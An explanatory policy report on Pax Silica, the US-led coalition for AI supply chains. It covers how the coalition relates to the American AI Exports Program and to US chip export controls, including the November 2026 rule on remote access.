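# Pax Silica in the Trump administration's AI strategy: technology exports, chip controls and critical minerals

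## The AI Action Plan and the coalition called Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led coalition of governments that works to secure the supply chains behind artificial intelligence (AI), from mines and power plants to chip factories and data centers. The name is Latin for "silicon peace". The State Department launched the coalition in Washington on December 12, 2025, when seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a short, non-binding text. By August 2026, the declaration had 25 signatories.

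Five months before Pax Silica's launch, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan's international chapter aims to get other countries to run on American AI while keeping the most sensitive parts of that AI from rivals, above all China, and these two aims are in tension. Pax Silica looks like the diplomatic arm of this strategy, through which Washington brings allies to build on American AI. It is harder to establish how fully the coalition fits that role, because securing supplies for American AI companies is different from winning customers for them.

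### The AI stack

A chatbot user interacts only with the application, the top layer of what the industry calls the AI stack. The layers below it are the measures that keep it secure, the model that produces the answers, the data behind the model, and, at the bottom, the data centers and their chips. A company or country that lacks one layer has to get it from someone else.

No country has everything needed for advanced AI, and the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* describes who supplies what. American firms design the most advanced chips and produce the leading models. But they depend on Taiwan to manufacture the chips, South Korea for high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that feeds an AI processor), the Netherlands for lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) and Japan for specialty chemicals. The Gulf states have energy and capital, Australia and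 the Nordic countries have minerals, and Israel has chip designers.

The United States therefore has much to sell at the top of the stack and much to buy further down, and the same group of allies could be its customers or its suppliers.

### What the White House wanted from allies

The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) starts from the premise that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. In the plan's third part, on diplomacy and security, the White House wrote that the United States must "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world" and turn its present lead into an enduring alliance, while stopping adversaries from free-riding on American work. The recommendations in this part cover exports to allies, Chinese influence in international bodies, and the enforcement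 of controls on AI chips.

The Trump administration actively promotes American AI abroad, whereas the Biden administration relied heavily on restricting chip exports, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025). Biden's approach culminated in the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, a set of global rules on who could have how much computing power. Allies objected to the framework. President Trump rescinded it.

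The plan uses the word "alliance" in two settings, and the difference matters for Pax Silica. In the discussion of exports, it means something close to a customer base. PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* summarized the policy as an offer of full AI stacks to allies that join "America's AI Alliance". Executive Order 14320, signed the day the plan was released, told the Commerce Department to set up a program for such packages. The phrase "AI global alliance" appears in the recommendations on protecting technology, where the White House directs federal agencies, led by the State Department, to write a "technology diplomacy strategic plan" for such an alliance.

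The trade publication MeriTalk describes the alliance's purpose narrowly, as keeping technologies that the United States wants to control out of adversaries' hands. The law firm Davis Polk reads the recommendation more broadly, saying that Washington would use the alliance both to encourage the adoption of American technology and to prevent other nations from supplying adversaries with restricted goods. Partners that did not cooperate would face pressure, and Davis Polk mentions secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

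Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) doubted that the result would be an alliance in the ordinary sense. It argued that if the United States became the dominant AI power, it would do so through market power while walking away from multilateral institutions. The criticism is persuasive about the plan's passages on exports but less so about those on controls, where Washington needs allied governments to act and cannot simply sell them something.

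### The Declaration of December 2025

Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, runs Pax Silica. He convened the first summit, and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, took part, according to an internal brief from Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) reported that American officials described the initiative as the State Department's flagship effort on AI and supply chain security.

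The Declaration is about a page long, and its full text is in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The signatories encourage partnership on eight "strategic stacks": software applications and platforms, frontier models, networks, computing and semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, logistics, minerals processing, and energy. This list is broader than the AI stack as exporters use the term, because it also covers minerals processing and energy.

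Three passages are relevant to whether the coalition spreads American AI. The signatories support "a shared and trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors". They "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full stack of AI technology. They also recognize the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies, and the word "respective" leaves each government with its own rules. The signatories promise only to try to provide access, and that promise applies to Japan or Israel as much as to the United States.

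The rest of the text covers investment security, trusted cables and data centers, excessive dependence on particular suppliers, and the market distortions caused by overcapacity and dumping. China fits the description of the problem, but the signatories do not name it. The text contains no budget, timetable, secretariat, procedure for admitting members or commitment to buy anything. It does not mention export licenses or use the word "American". The Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* called the launch "clear on purpose yet vague on implementation", and argued that the vagueness gave a country like Australia an opening to shape what came next.

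### Who has signed

According to the official Australian list, Pax Silica had seven signatories on December 12: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It then grew in stages.

| When | New signatories | Countries in total |
|---|---|---|
| December 12, 2025 | The seven founders | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February 2026 | India | 10 |
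| March to June 2026, before the second summit | Sweden, Finland, Philippines, Norway, Greece | 15 |
| Late June 2026 | Germany, Portugal, Kazakhstan, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay; also the European Union | 24, plus the EU |
| July 31, 2026 | Italy | 25, plus the EU |

India joined quickly. It had no part in the December meeting, and domestic critics complained that the country had missed its chance. The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced only in January that Washington would invite India, which signed in February on the last day of the AI summit it hosted (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The June summit in Washington changed the coalition's character more than India's entry had. Until then, most members had an obvious role in making chips or in financing and powering data centers. Six Latin American states then joined, and the European Commission's *Commission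 signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced on June 25 that the Commission had signed for the whole EU.

Published counts of Pax Silica participants differ, mostly for simple reasons. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine new parties in June. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), which drew on the State Department's list, reports ten, and the EU probably accounts for the difference. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, although Taiwan has only endorsed the principles through a separate arrangement and has not signed. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, counts 25 signatories by August.

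It is hard to tell whether the Netherlands has signed, which matters because the lithography machines come from there. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts it among the founders, together with the United Arab Emirates. The Australian list has neither, and the DFAT brief suggests the error arose because both countries attended the summit. In June, IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) named the Netherlands among the new signatories. However, the other countries already account for Bean's total of 24, and other accounts have called the Netherlands a "non-signing partner". It is more likely that the Dutch take part without having signed.

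More countries, 35 in all, signed a second document from the June summit, the AI Opportunity Statement, which commits them to favor growth over strict regulation of AI. A country can sign it without joining Pax Silica, so the 35 signatories are not necessarily all members.

As Pax Silica has grown, Bean writes, critics have called it non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States. They also object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico while admitting countries with a smaller role in the industry. Bean still thinks it is the best-placed grouping of its kind.

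### The San Francisco Declaration

A smaller group of ten governments went further on November 15, 2026, perhaps in answer to the charge of vagueness. At what the State Department called a Founders Retreat, they signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the first ten countries to have signed the original Declaration: the seven founders, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. None of them is in the EU or Latin America.

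*US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) gives the fullest account of the new declaration. The declaration ties economic security to national security and gives the signatories a shared description of what they mean to protect, which covers sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories worry about disruption and hostile control of this infrastructure, and about exposure of the data that flows through it.

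They also propose five working groups, which would cover pro-innovation policy, the adoption of "super intelligence" (the administration's newer term for advanced AI) across the economy, cooperation across the technology stack, secure supply-chain hubs, and security and resilience. The State Department presented all this as the step from principle to practice, saying the members now had "a common baseline and a path to act on it", according to the Times of Oman.

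The baseline improves on the 2025 text, which mentioned sensitive technologies without describing them. Governments that want to stop the same leaks need to agree on what counts as a leak. The path is less clear. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) that it leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments. The pact is also somewhat weaker at protecting chip technology because neither Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, nor the Netherlands, which makes the machines for printing them, has signed it.

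### China's rival organization

Days after the White House published its plan in July 2025, China presented its own, with a proposal for an international AI cooperation body in Shanghai. That body became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*, Beijing wanted a consensus-based system anchored in the United Nations, with help for poorer countries to build up their own AI, while Washington wanted an alliance around American infrastructure and norms. Chinese official media have continued to support Beijing's position. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the declaration's ten signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security.

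Singapore and Kazakhstan reportedly belong to both Pax Silica and the organization in Shanghai, which is evidence against the word "exclusive". Singapore is the stronger example because it was also a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Nothing in the 2025 Declaration forbids belonging to both. The signatories undertook to reduce "excessive dependencies", which a government can do while still talking to Beijing about AI governance.

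The overlap has limited significance because WAICO is a forum for governance and development. Membership does not show whose chips a country buys or whether it lets controlled goods through its ports. But the overlap does show that the two groups are not closed blocs, and that signing with Washington does not settle a country's technological allegiance. If Pax Silica moves its members toward American AI, it must do so without requiring exclusivity.

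### What would make it a diplomatic arm

"Diplomatic arm" is a loose phrase, but four conditions make it more precise. The first is mandate: official documents give the coalition the job of bringing allies onto American AI. The second is promotion: the coalition helps sell American packages. The third is access: membership changes how American export controls apply to a country. The fourth is supply: the coalition brings minerals, sites or money to the stack. Pax Silica could meet one condition and fail another. A minerals club with no part in sales would meet only the supply condition, and a club whose members got chips more easily could meet the access condition even if no official had written down that purpose.

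The AI Action Plan does not name Pax Silica, which did not yet exist, but Pax Silica fits the plan's proposed "AI global alliance" rather well. The State Department runs it, most of its members are American allies or partners, and in San Francisco ten of them took up the protection of sensitive technology, which was the proposed alliance's main purpose. But the connection is an inference. The 2025 Declaration does not mention the plan, and it describes a shared ecosystem of vendors in which a Korean or Israeli firm has as good a place as an American one.

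Helberg has come closer to talking about adoption. At the June summit, according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026), he called the coalition "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" and argued that governments should treat AI as an opportunity and not chiefly as something to restrict. As he described it, the AI Opportunity Statement supports pro-growth policies, trusted technology ecosystems and investment in infrastructure. Countries that follow such policies would be easier markets for American companies, though this is still some way short of an instruction to sell.

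Analysts disagree about what the coalition is for. The Carnegie Endowment article notes that the Indian press took Pax Silica for a semiconductor grouping, while others saw a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. According to the article, the State Department has said from the start that the coalition is more about AI than semiconductors. The Elcano Royal Institute, writing on the geopolitics of chips, sees it as an attempt to set a "political and material perimeter" around the industry. The 2025 text supports Carnegie's reading, since semiconductors share one of the eight entries in its list, while models and applications have entries of their own. The San Francisco text strengthens Elcano's case because it addresses theft, illicit transfer and hostile control. Either purpose would have a basis in the AI Action Plan, but only the focus on AI leads toward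 allies building on American AI, because a perimeter keeps technology in regardless of who made it.

In an explanatory statement for the 2027 budget, the Senate Appropriations Committee calls for a State Department strategy that covers Pax Silica, foreign AI technologies and American interests, according to Bureaucracy Times. The statement is not an enacted requirement, but it suggests that the senators had not seen a satisfactory strategy nearly a year after the launch.

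Pax Silica therefore partly meets the mandate condition. Its founding text and the State Department's description of it as a flagship clearly give it a mandate to secure supply chains, and since November 2026 ten of its members have added protecting technology to that mandate. The case for a mandate to spread American AI rests on Pax Silica's resemblance to the alliance in the plan and on the general message of Helberg's speeches.

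## The American AI Exports Program and its link to the coalition

The Commerce Department, not the State Department, runs the American AI Exports Program. The program is older than Pax Silica and has its own rules, applicants and sales staff. To meet the promotion condition, Pax Silica would have to bring the program customers or otherwise help American vendors.

### What Executive Order 14320 set up

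Executive Order 14320 made it US policy to support the deployment of American-made AI around the world and to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The order required the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the State Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to create the American AI Exports Program and invite proposals from consortia of companies. The Commerce Department summarized the order in an October 2025 request for information in the Federal Register.

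Each consortium had to offer a full-stack export package covering all five layers of the AI stack. It also had to name target countries or regions, explain who would build, own and operate the data centers, list the federal help it wanted, and comply with export controls.

The Secretary of Commerce chooses among the proposals after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. Financing for the chosen packages goes through the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, an interagency body that the Secretary of State chairs in consultation with Commerce and the US Trade Representative. Its members can offer loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

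The State Department therefore has a say in which packages receive support, and it chairs the group of agencies that arranges financing for them. The department also runs Pax Silica, so its role here is the most likely link between the two efforts. The group could, for example, steer loans toward a data center in a Pax Silica member country. But Commerce's summary of the order includes no preference for any group of countries.

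### From questions to a call for proposals

The October 2025 request contained 28 questions for the public. One was whether the government should create a "trusted partner" program for foreign countries and companies, how a country that wanted to buy a package might qualify, and what it would gain. The Pax Silica Declaration, signed six weeks later, also refers to trusted partners. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed something similar in a public comment, with priority for countries with a strong record of following American economic-security practices. Either idea would have given Commerce a reason to favor Pax Silica members.

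Commerce adopted neither. Industry groups, including the Chamber of Commerce, had asked for 15 more days to comment, and Axios' *Commerce extends Trump's AI exports program deadline* (2025) reported that Commerce granted the extension. By March 2026, the rollout had been "delayed and sometimes marred by confusion", according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026). The call for proposals opened on April 1 and closed on June 30.

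Commerce set out the rules in the Federal Register (2026). The first round was for "pre-set" consortia, which are standing teams that offer a complete stack and do not need a buyer yet. An American company must lead each consortium as its "anchor member". The largest supplier in each layer must belong to the consortium, and limits on foreign firms vary by layer.

| Layer | What it includes | Who can be the main supplier |
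|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | An American firm, with a rare exception for a foreign firm in its home market |
| Data | Data pipelines and labeling systems | Any firm from outside the "countries of concern" |
| Models | AI models and systems | A firm at least 51% American-owned and controlled, with the same rare exception |
| Security | Protection for models and systems | Any firm from outside the "countries of concern" |
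| Applications | Tools for particular sectors or tasks | Any firm from outside the "countries of concern" |

"Countries of concern" is a category in American defense law, and for this program it chiefly means China. A consortium cannot have members, subcontractors or local partners from these countries, or use their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It must disclose any hardware or infrastructure from these countries' companies, which suggests that a package could still include some Chinese components.

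At least 51% of the value of the hardware layer is supposed to be US content. A package that meets this threshold gets a presumption in its favor, but Commerce can still accept one that falls short. A strict threshold might have excluded packages built around processors that American firms design, because Commerce counts value from manufacturing in the United States, but Taiwan makes the most advanced chips.

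The exception for foreign firms is for what Commerce calls National Champion Enterprises. In exceptional cases, such a company can be the main hardware supplier or provide the models, but only in a package for its own country. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) gives the example of the French developer Mistral, which could provide the models for a package aimed at France if American companies supplied the hardware and other layers. It could not do the same for Germany as a national champion. (The term is easy to confuse with the administration's reported plan to name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, all American companies, as "AI national champions".)

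Firms from partner countries can also take part in other ways. They can lead the data, security or applications layer in any market and supply a smaller share of the hardware. A package can also include a foreign open-weight model if an American-owned company deploys, secures and supports it. According to GPPi, Nokia, Ericsson, Schneider Electric, SAP and Siemens showed some enthusiasm for the 2025 request. These options all depend on a firm's nationality and the target market. A company from South Korea, a founder of Pax Silica, gets the same terms as one from Canada, which is not a member.

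### What designation brings

Commerce judges each package by whether it serves the national interest, considering its compliance with the program's rules, its potential to advance the order's goals, its national security risks, and its cybersecurity. Commerce uses no scoring formula and does not cap the number of designations. A consortium has a stronger case if American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and a product from a country of concern, but Commerce can designate a package for any foreign market.

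A designated package goes on a "menu" that American officials present to foreign buyers. Its suppliers may also get introductions to foreign officials, priority review of export license applications, and referrals to federal lenders. Designation does not guarantee a license, a loan or a sale, and Commerce can still support a competitor.

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) announced on July 6 that companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline. David Fogel, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Global Markets, told a congressional hearing that this was probably three times the department's internal estimate, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). But former Commerce officials thought it was far fewer than expected, according to a Politico report that GPPi cites.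 The number is weak evidence of foreign demand because applicants did not need a buyer and a company could join several consortia.

On November 16, 2026, Commerce designated 33 packages under the program's new name, the American SI Exports Program. Nineteen companies lead the packages, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, and several lead more than one, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). Commerce had intended to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application, which would have put most decisions in September.

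A second route opened on November 30 for "on-demand" consortia, which companies form around a particular foreign deal. These consortia need to supply only the layers the deal requires. A country that has its own data centers and wants to run American models in them would probably find this route more useful than the menu.

### How a government might buy Salesforce's package

Salesforce, best known for software that companies use to manage their customers, leads one of the 33 consortia. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describes what it is selling:

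- **Hardware and infrastructure:** Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, which runs on US infrastructure.
- **Data:** Informatica, which handles data governance.
- **Models:** Salesforce's own xGen models, along with models from other companies.
- **Security:** a required layer, for which Stan names no particular product.
- **Applications:** AI agents that customers run through Salesforce's Agentforce platform.

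Suppose a ministry in the Philippines, a Pax Silica member, wants AI agents to handle routine requests from citizens. An American commercial officer could show the ministry the menu and introduce its officials to Salesforce. A consortium has to be able to supply all five layers, but the ministry could buy the whole package or only some layers. It would still follow its own procurement rules and could choose a competitor.

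If the deal involved controlled technology, the supplier would apply for an export license, and the application could get priority review. If the ministry needed financing, Commerce could refer the project to a federal lender such as the Export-Import Bank, which would apply its usual lending standards. The ministry would sign a contract only after that. Under the program's rules, all of these steps would be the same if the Philippines had never joined Pax Silica.

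### Would the deals happen anyway?

Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it may not need Washington's help to find foreign customers. Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil raised this problem about the program as a whole in Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), shortly before the first applications were due. They support the program's aim because China could make its technology the default in Southeast Asia, Latin America and elsewhere, as it did with 5G networks in parts of the developing world. But they argue that the program could get credit for deals American companies would have made anyway.

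Winter-Levy and Tawil judge the program by additionality, meaning whether federal support changes what happens. Commerce left companies to pick target markets, named no priority countries and did not define the national interest. The first project to carry the program's label was an AI data center in South Korea, a close ally where American vendors were already established. Winter-Levy and Tawil would rather have Commerce ask each applicant what is blocking a deal and how federal help would remove the obstacle. They concede that the deals that most need government support are also the most likely to make no commercial sense, which complicates their test.

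They also worry that a full stack backed by the US government may put off countries that want American technology but do not want to look dependent on it. France, for example, put its government health data on Microsoft's cloud, faced years of controversy over possible American access, and eventually moved to a French vendor. Foreign customers' access to American technology can also be unreliable. When the administration temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026, Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* pointed out that it is hard to export a full stack while withholding the best models.

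The administration's case rests on scale and on the race with China. In *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that promoting full AI stacks would strengthen American security and deepen ties with allies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke of sharing a "trusted, sovereign AI stack", apparently to reassure governments that fear dependence. Outside government, the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* supports the program, noting that American chip companies hold about half the world market and make roughly three-quarters of their sales abroad. These figures show how much exports matter to the companies, but also that they built a large export business without the program.

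Commerce's rules partly address additionality by favoring packages for markets where American support could decide the choice between American and Chinese technology. The on-demand route may also help, because each application starts from a real opportunity. But the rules do not require packages to target such markets, so Commerce can still designate one for a market where American companies would win without support.

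Giving priority to Pax Silica members would direct much of the program's help to places that need it least. Winter-Levy and Tawil want the program to concentrate on large countries that might otherwise adopt Chinese technology, and GPPi expects it to focus on markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, none of which has joined the coalition. Many members, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, are close allies where American companies already sell a great deal, although some newer members, such as the Philippines and Kazakhstan, may be more contested.

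### Who does the selling

The Foreign Commercial Service, Commerce's network of trade officers, leads the program's work overseas. It has about 200 people and is present at only about a third of American diplomatic posts, IANS reported from the July 2026 hearing. Officials at the hearing warned that the Commerce and State Departments might not have enough staff for their growing commercial work, and doubts also arose about who was responsible for what. Fogel answered that the service's offices cover about 95% of the world's economic output.

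An office in a large economy counts toward the 95% coverage even if it has only a few people, and they have to promote other American exports as well as the 33 packages. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* also warns that the government lacks the diplomatic and technical capacity to arrange deals in every market, and that the program has only modest funds. The State Department has diplomats in many places where the commercial service does not, and Pax Silica gives them regular contact with officials who work on AI, so the coalition could help even without a formal role in the program.

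### Ties between the program and Pax Silica

No published rule gives Pax Silica members a better chance of buying a designated package, or a lower price. The call for proposals does not mention the coalition. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page offers help with deals between designated consortia and "trusted foreign buyers", but it does not equate those buyers with Pax Silica members. The coalition is not known to have arranged the sale of any designated package, though the packages had been available for less than three weeks by early December.

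Deals with individual members do not link the program to the coalition either. The South Korean data center was in a founding member, but it was a project under Commerce's program and came before the designations. In November 2026, Commerce announced an agreement to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar, another member (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Commerce made that agreement directly with the Qatari government, and its summary does not mention Pax Silica or a designated package.

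The political connection is stronger. When discussing Pax Silica, Helberg has also promoted the exports program, calling it "the United States' signature AI diplomacy initiative", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. This shows that he considers the two efforts part of the same policy, and suggests that he sees Commerce's program, rather than his own coalition, as the main way to spread American AI. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) likewise presented the AI Opportunity Statement from the June summit as part of an effort to get allies to use American AI instead of Chinese models. But signing the statement does not commit a country to buy anything.

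The coalition's most direct help for buyers is a pilot "concierge service" that the State Department offered to members at the same summit. According to ExecutiveGov, it helps members and their industry leaders get what they need for AI, including power, cooling systems, software and hardware. It also promotes secure supply chains and cryptographic verification, which checks that products are authentic and have not been tampered with.

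This is a form of promotion, since a government that asks the State Department for help buying AI equipment will probably hear about American suppliers. The service also covers some of the same products as the packages on Commerce's menu. But ExecutiveGov mentions the exports program only as policy background, and it does not say that the service steers buyers to designated packages or even to American products. Pax Silica therefore meets the promotion condition only weakly. It helps members buy AI technology, and its leader speaks in favor of Commerce's program, but selling American packages remains Commerce's job.

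## Export controls and what members can count on

The Commerce Department promotes American AI packages abroad and also controls exports of their most sensitive component, the chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which advanced chips can leave the country and who can have them. Pax Silica meets the access condition if joining it changes how BIS's rules apply to a member.

### How chip licensing works

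Whether a shipment needs an export license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. American regulations classify advanced AI chips as 3A090 and computers that contain them as 4A090. For some destinations, the classification alone is enough to require a license. BIS also requires a license to supply these chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the requirement by taking delivery at an office in Singapore.

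The controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. A buyer may need its own license to ship the chip to another country or transfer it to another company in the same country. The Foreign Direct Product Rule also extends the controls to chips made in Taiwan.

BIS usually rejects license applications that it reviews under a "presumption of denial". Under "case-by-case review", it starts without that presumption but can still refuse. A country is therefore in the best position when exports to it need no license. Designated packages may get faster review, but this is worth much less because BIS can still reject them.

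### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule. The rule extended the license requirement for chips to the whole world, with exceptions. It also put the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some advanced closed models under export control for the first time.

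The rule effectively sorted countries into tiers. It capped the number of AI chips that could go to most countries but exempted a group of allies with strong technology protection rules, Export Compliance Daily reported. Embargoed countries such as China and Russia were in the bottom tier. Data centers that met strict security conditions could use a separate licensing track.

The diffusion rule placed eighteen allies in its top tier, including Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which all later helped to found Pax Silica. It left out Israel and Singapore, also founders, as well as Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. So half of the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration would have faced limits on their chip purchases under the rule.

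Companies had until May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration promised a replacement but never fully defined it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This left companies unsure which parts of the old rule still applied. BIS formally removed the old rule only in November 2026, along with the control on model weights.

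Instead of using tiers, the administration has made separate decisions about countries, companies and deals, such as the agreement on chips for Qatar. This suited governments that had resented their place in the Biden ranking, but it also removed the easiest way to tie chip access to Pax Silica membership. If there were still a published list of favored countries, Washington could have moved Singapore or India up a tier when they signed, but now a member that wants better access has to negotiate for it.

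### Chip sales to China

The administration has meanwhile relaxed its policy on selling chips to China. In December 2025, four days before the Pax Silica launch, President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips going to China and Macau. The change did not cover more powerful chips.

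Selling Nvidia chips to Chinese companies does not conflict with the text of the Pax Silica Declaration. The Declaration addresses members' excessive dependence on particular suppliers, whereas a Chinese company that runs on Nvidia chips depends on the United States. Supporters also argue that these sales keep Chinese developers from moving to Chinese processors.

Washington wants its partners to forgo business with China and to police the flow of chips to China through their territory, at some cost to their own companies. That is politically harder to ask for when an American company can apply to sell some of the same chips to China directly.

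### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a much stricter measure for publication on November 16, 2026, the day after the San Francisco Declaration. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two main controls on AI chips, one on whom a data center serves and one on where the chips are going.

The control on remote access closes a gap in the older rules. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip without a license could therefore rent the same chip in a data center in Malaysia. Exporters now need a license if they know advanced chips will go to a foreign data center that supplies a "significant volume" of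 computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China is the most important of these countries.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores nearly 16,000, and about 760 of them would reach the threshold. That is a small cluster compared with those used to train leading models, so the control also covers fairly modest rentals.

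An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network. If a data center begins to supply Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips are installed, its owner or operator then needs a license, even if they had no part in the original export. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, because it does not consider them the same security threat.

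Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes checking for direct or indirect ownership or control from China or the other countries concerned. A data center operator in Singapore, for example, has to find out whether the local company renting its servers is a subsidiary or shell of a Chinese parent. "Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so an operator cannot escape the rule by avoiding the question.

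The country-based control adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal, to the destinations for which advanced chips need a license. Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the transaction meets certain reporting requirements. The exemption does not cover the control on remote access, so an American cloud company still needs a license for chips it will use to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

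Two press accounts differ from BIS's text on the rule's reach and dates. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, placed the affected data centers in the embargoed countries. BIS's text covers data centers "wherever located" and applies the rule based on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reported that the rule would start 90 days after publication, but it took effect on publication, on November 19. The 90 days are for data centers that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. Those data centers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS is accepting public comments until January 19.

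The rule's timing is partly due to a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centers across Southeast Asia. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating the company. On November 12, Nvidia's chief executive resigned after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* linked the resignation to increased concern about rented computing in the region. But Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", and Morrison Foerster writes that the industry had expected parts of it. The scandal probably explains the rule's release that week better than its contents.

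### Singapore before and after

Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before BIS named it as a diversion risk. It is the only Pax Silica member among the five newly listed countries, and its listing is the clearest evidence that membership does not protect a country from being named.

| Situation in Singapore | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Singaporean data center company buys advanced AI chips | No license for most purchases | License |
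| An American cloud company buys them for its Singapore data center | No license for most purchases | No license because of the destination, subject to reporting |
| A Chinese company's local subsidiary buys them | License | License |
| A data center rents computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company | No license for the rental | License |
| A data center rents a Chinese company less than the threshold | No license for the rental | No license for the rental |

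Whether a data center needs a license can therefore depend on where its owner is headquartered. Garekar calls this a two-tier market, in which local and other non-American operators need licenses while companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. Even a Singaporean operator with an excellent compliance record needs a license. A local business that needs computing power soon may find it easier to rent from an American company, which would spread American AI in Singapore at the expense of Singaporean companies. That fits Chatham House's description of a strategy aimed at winning customers more than partners.

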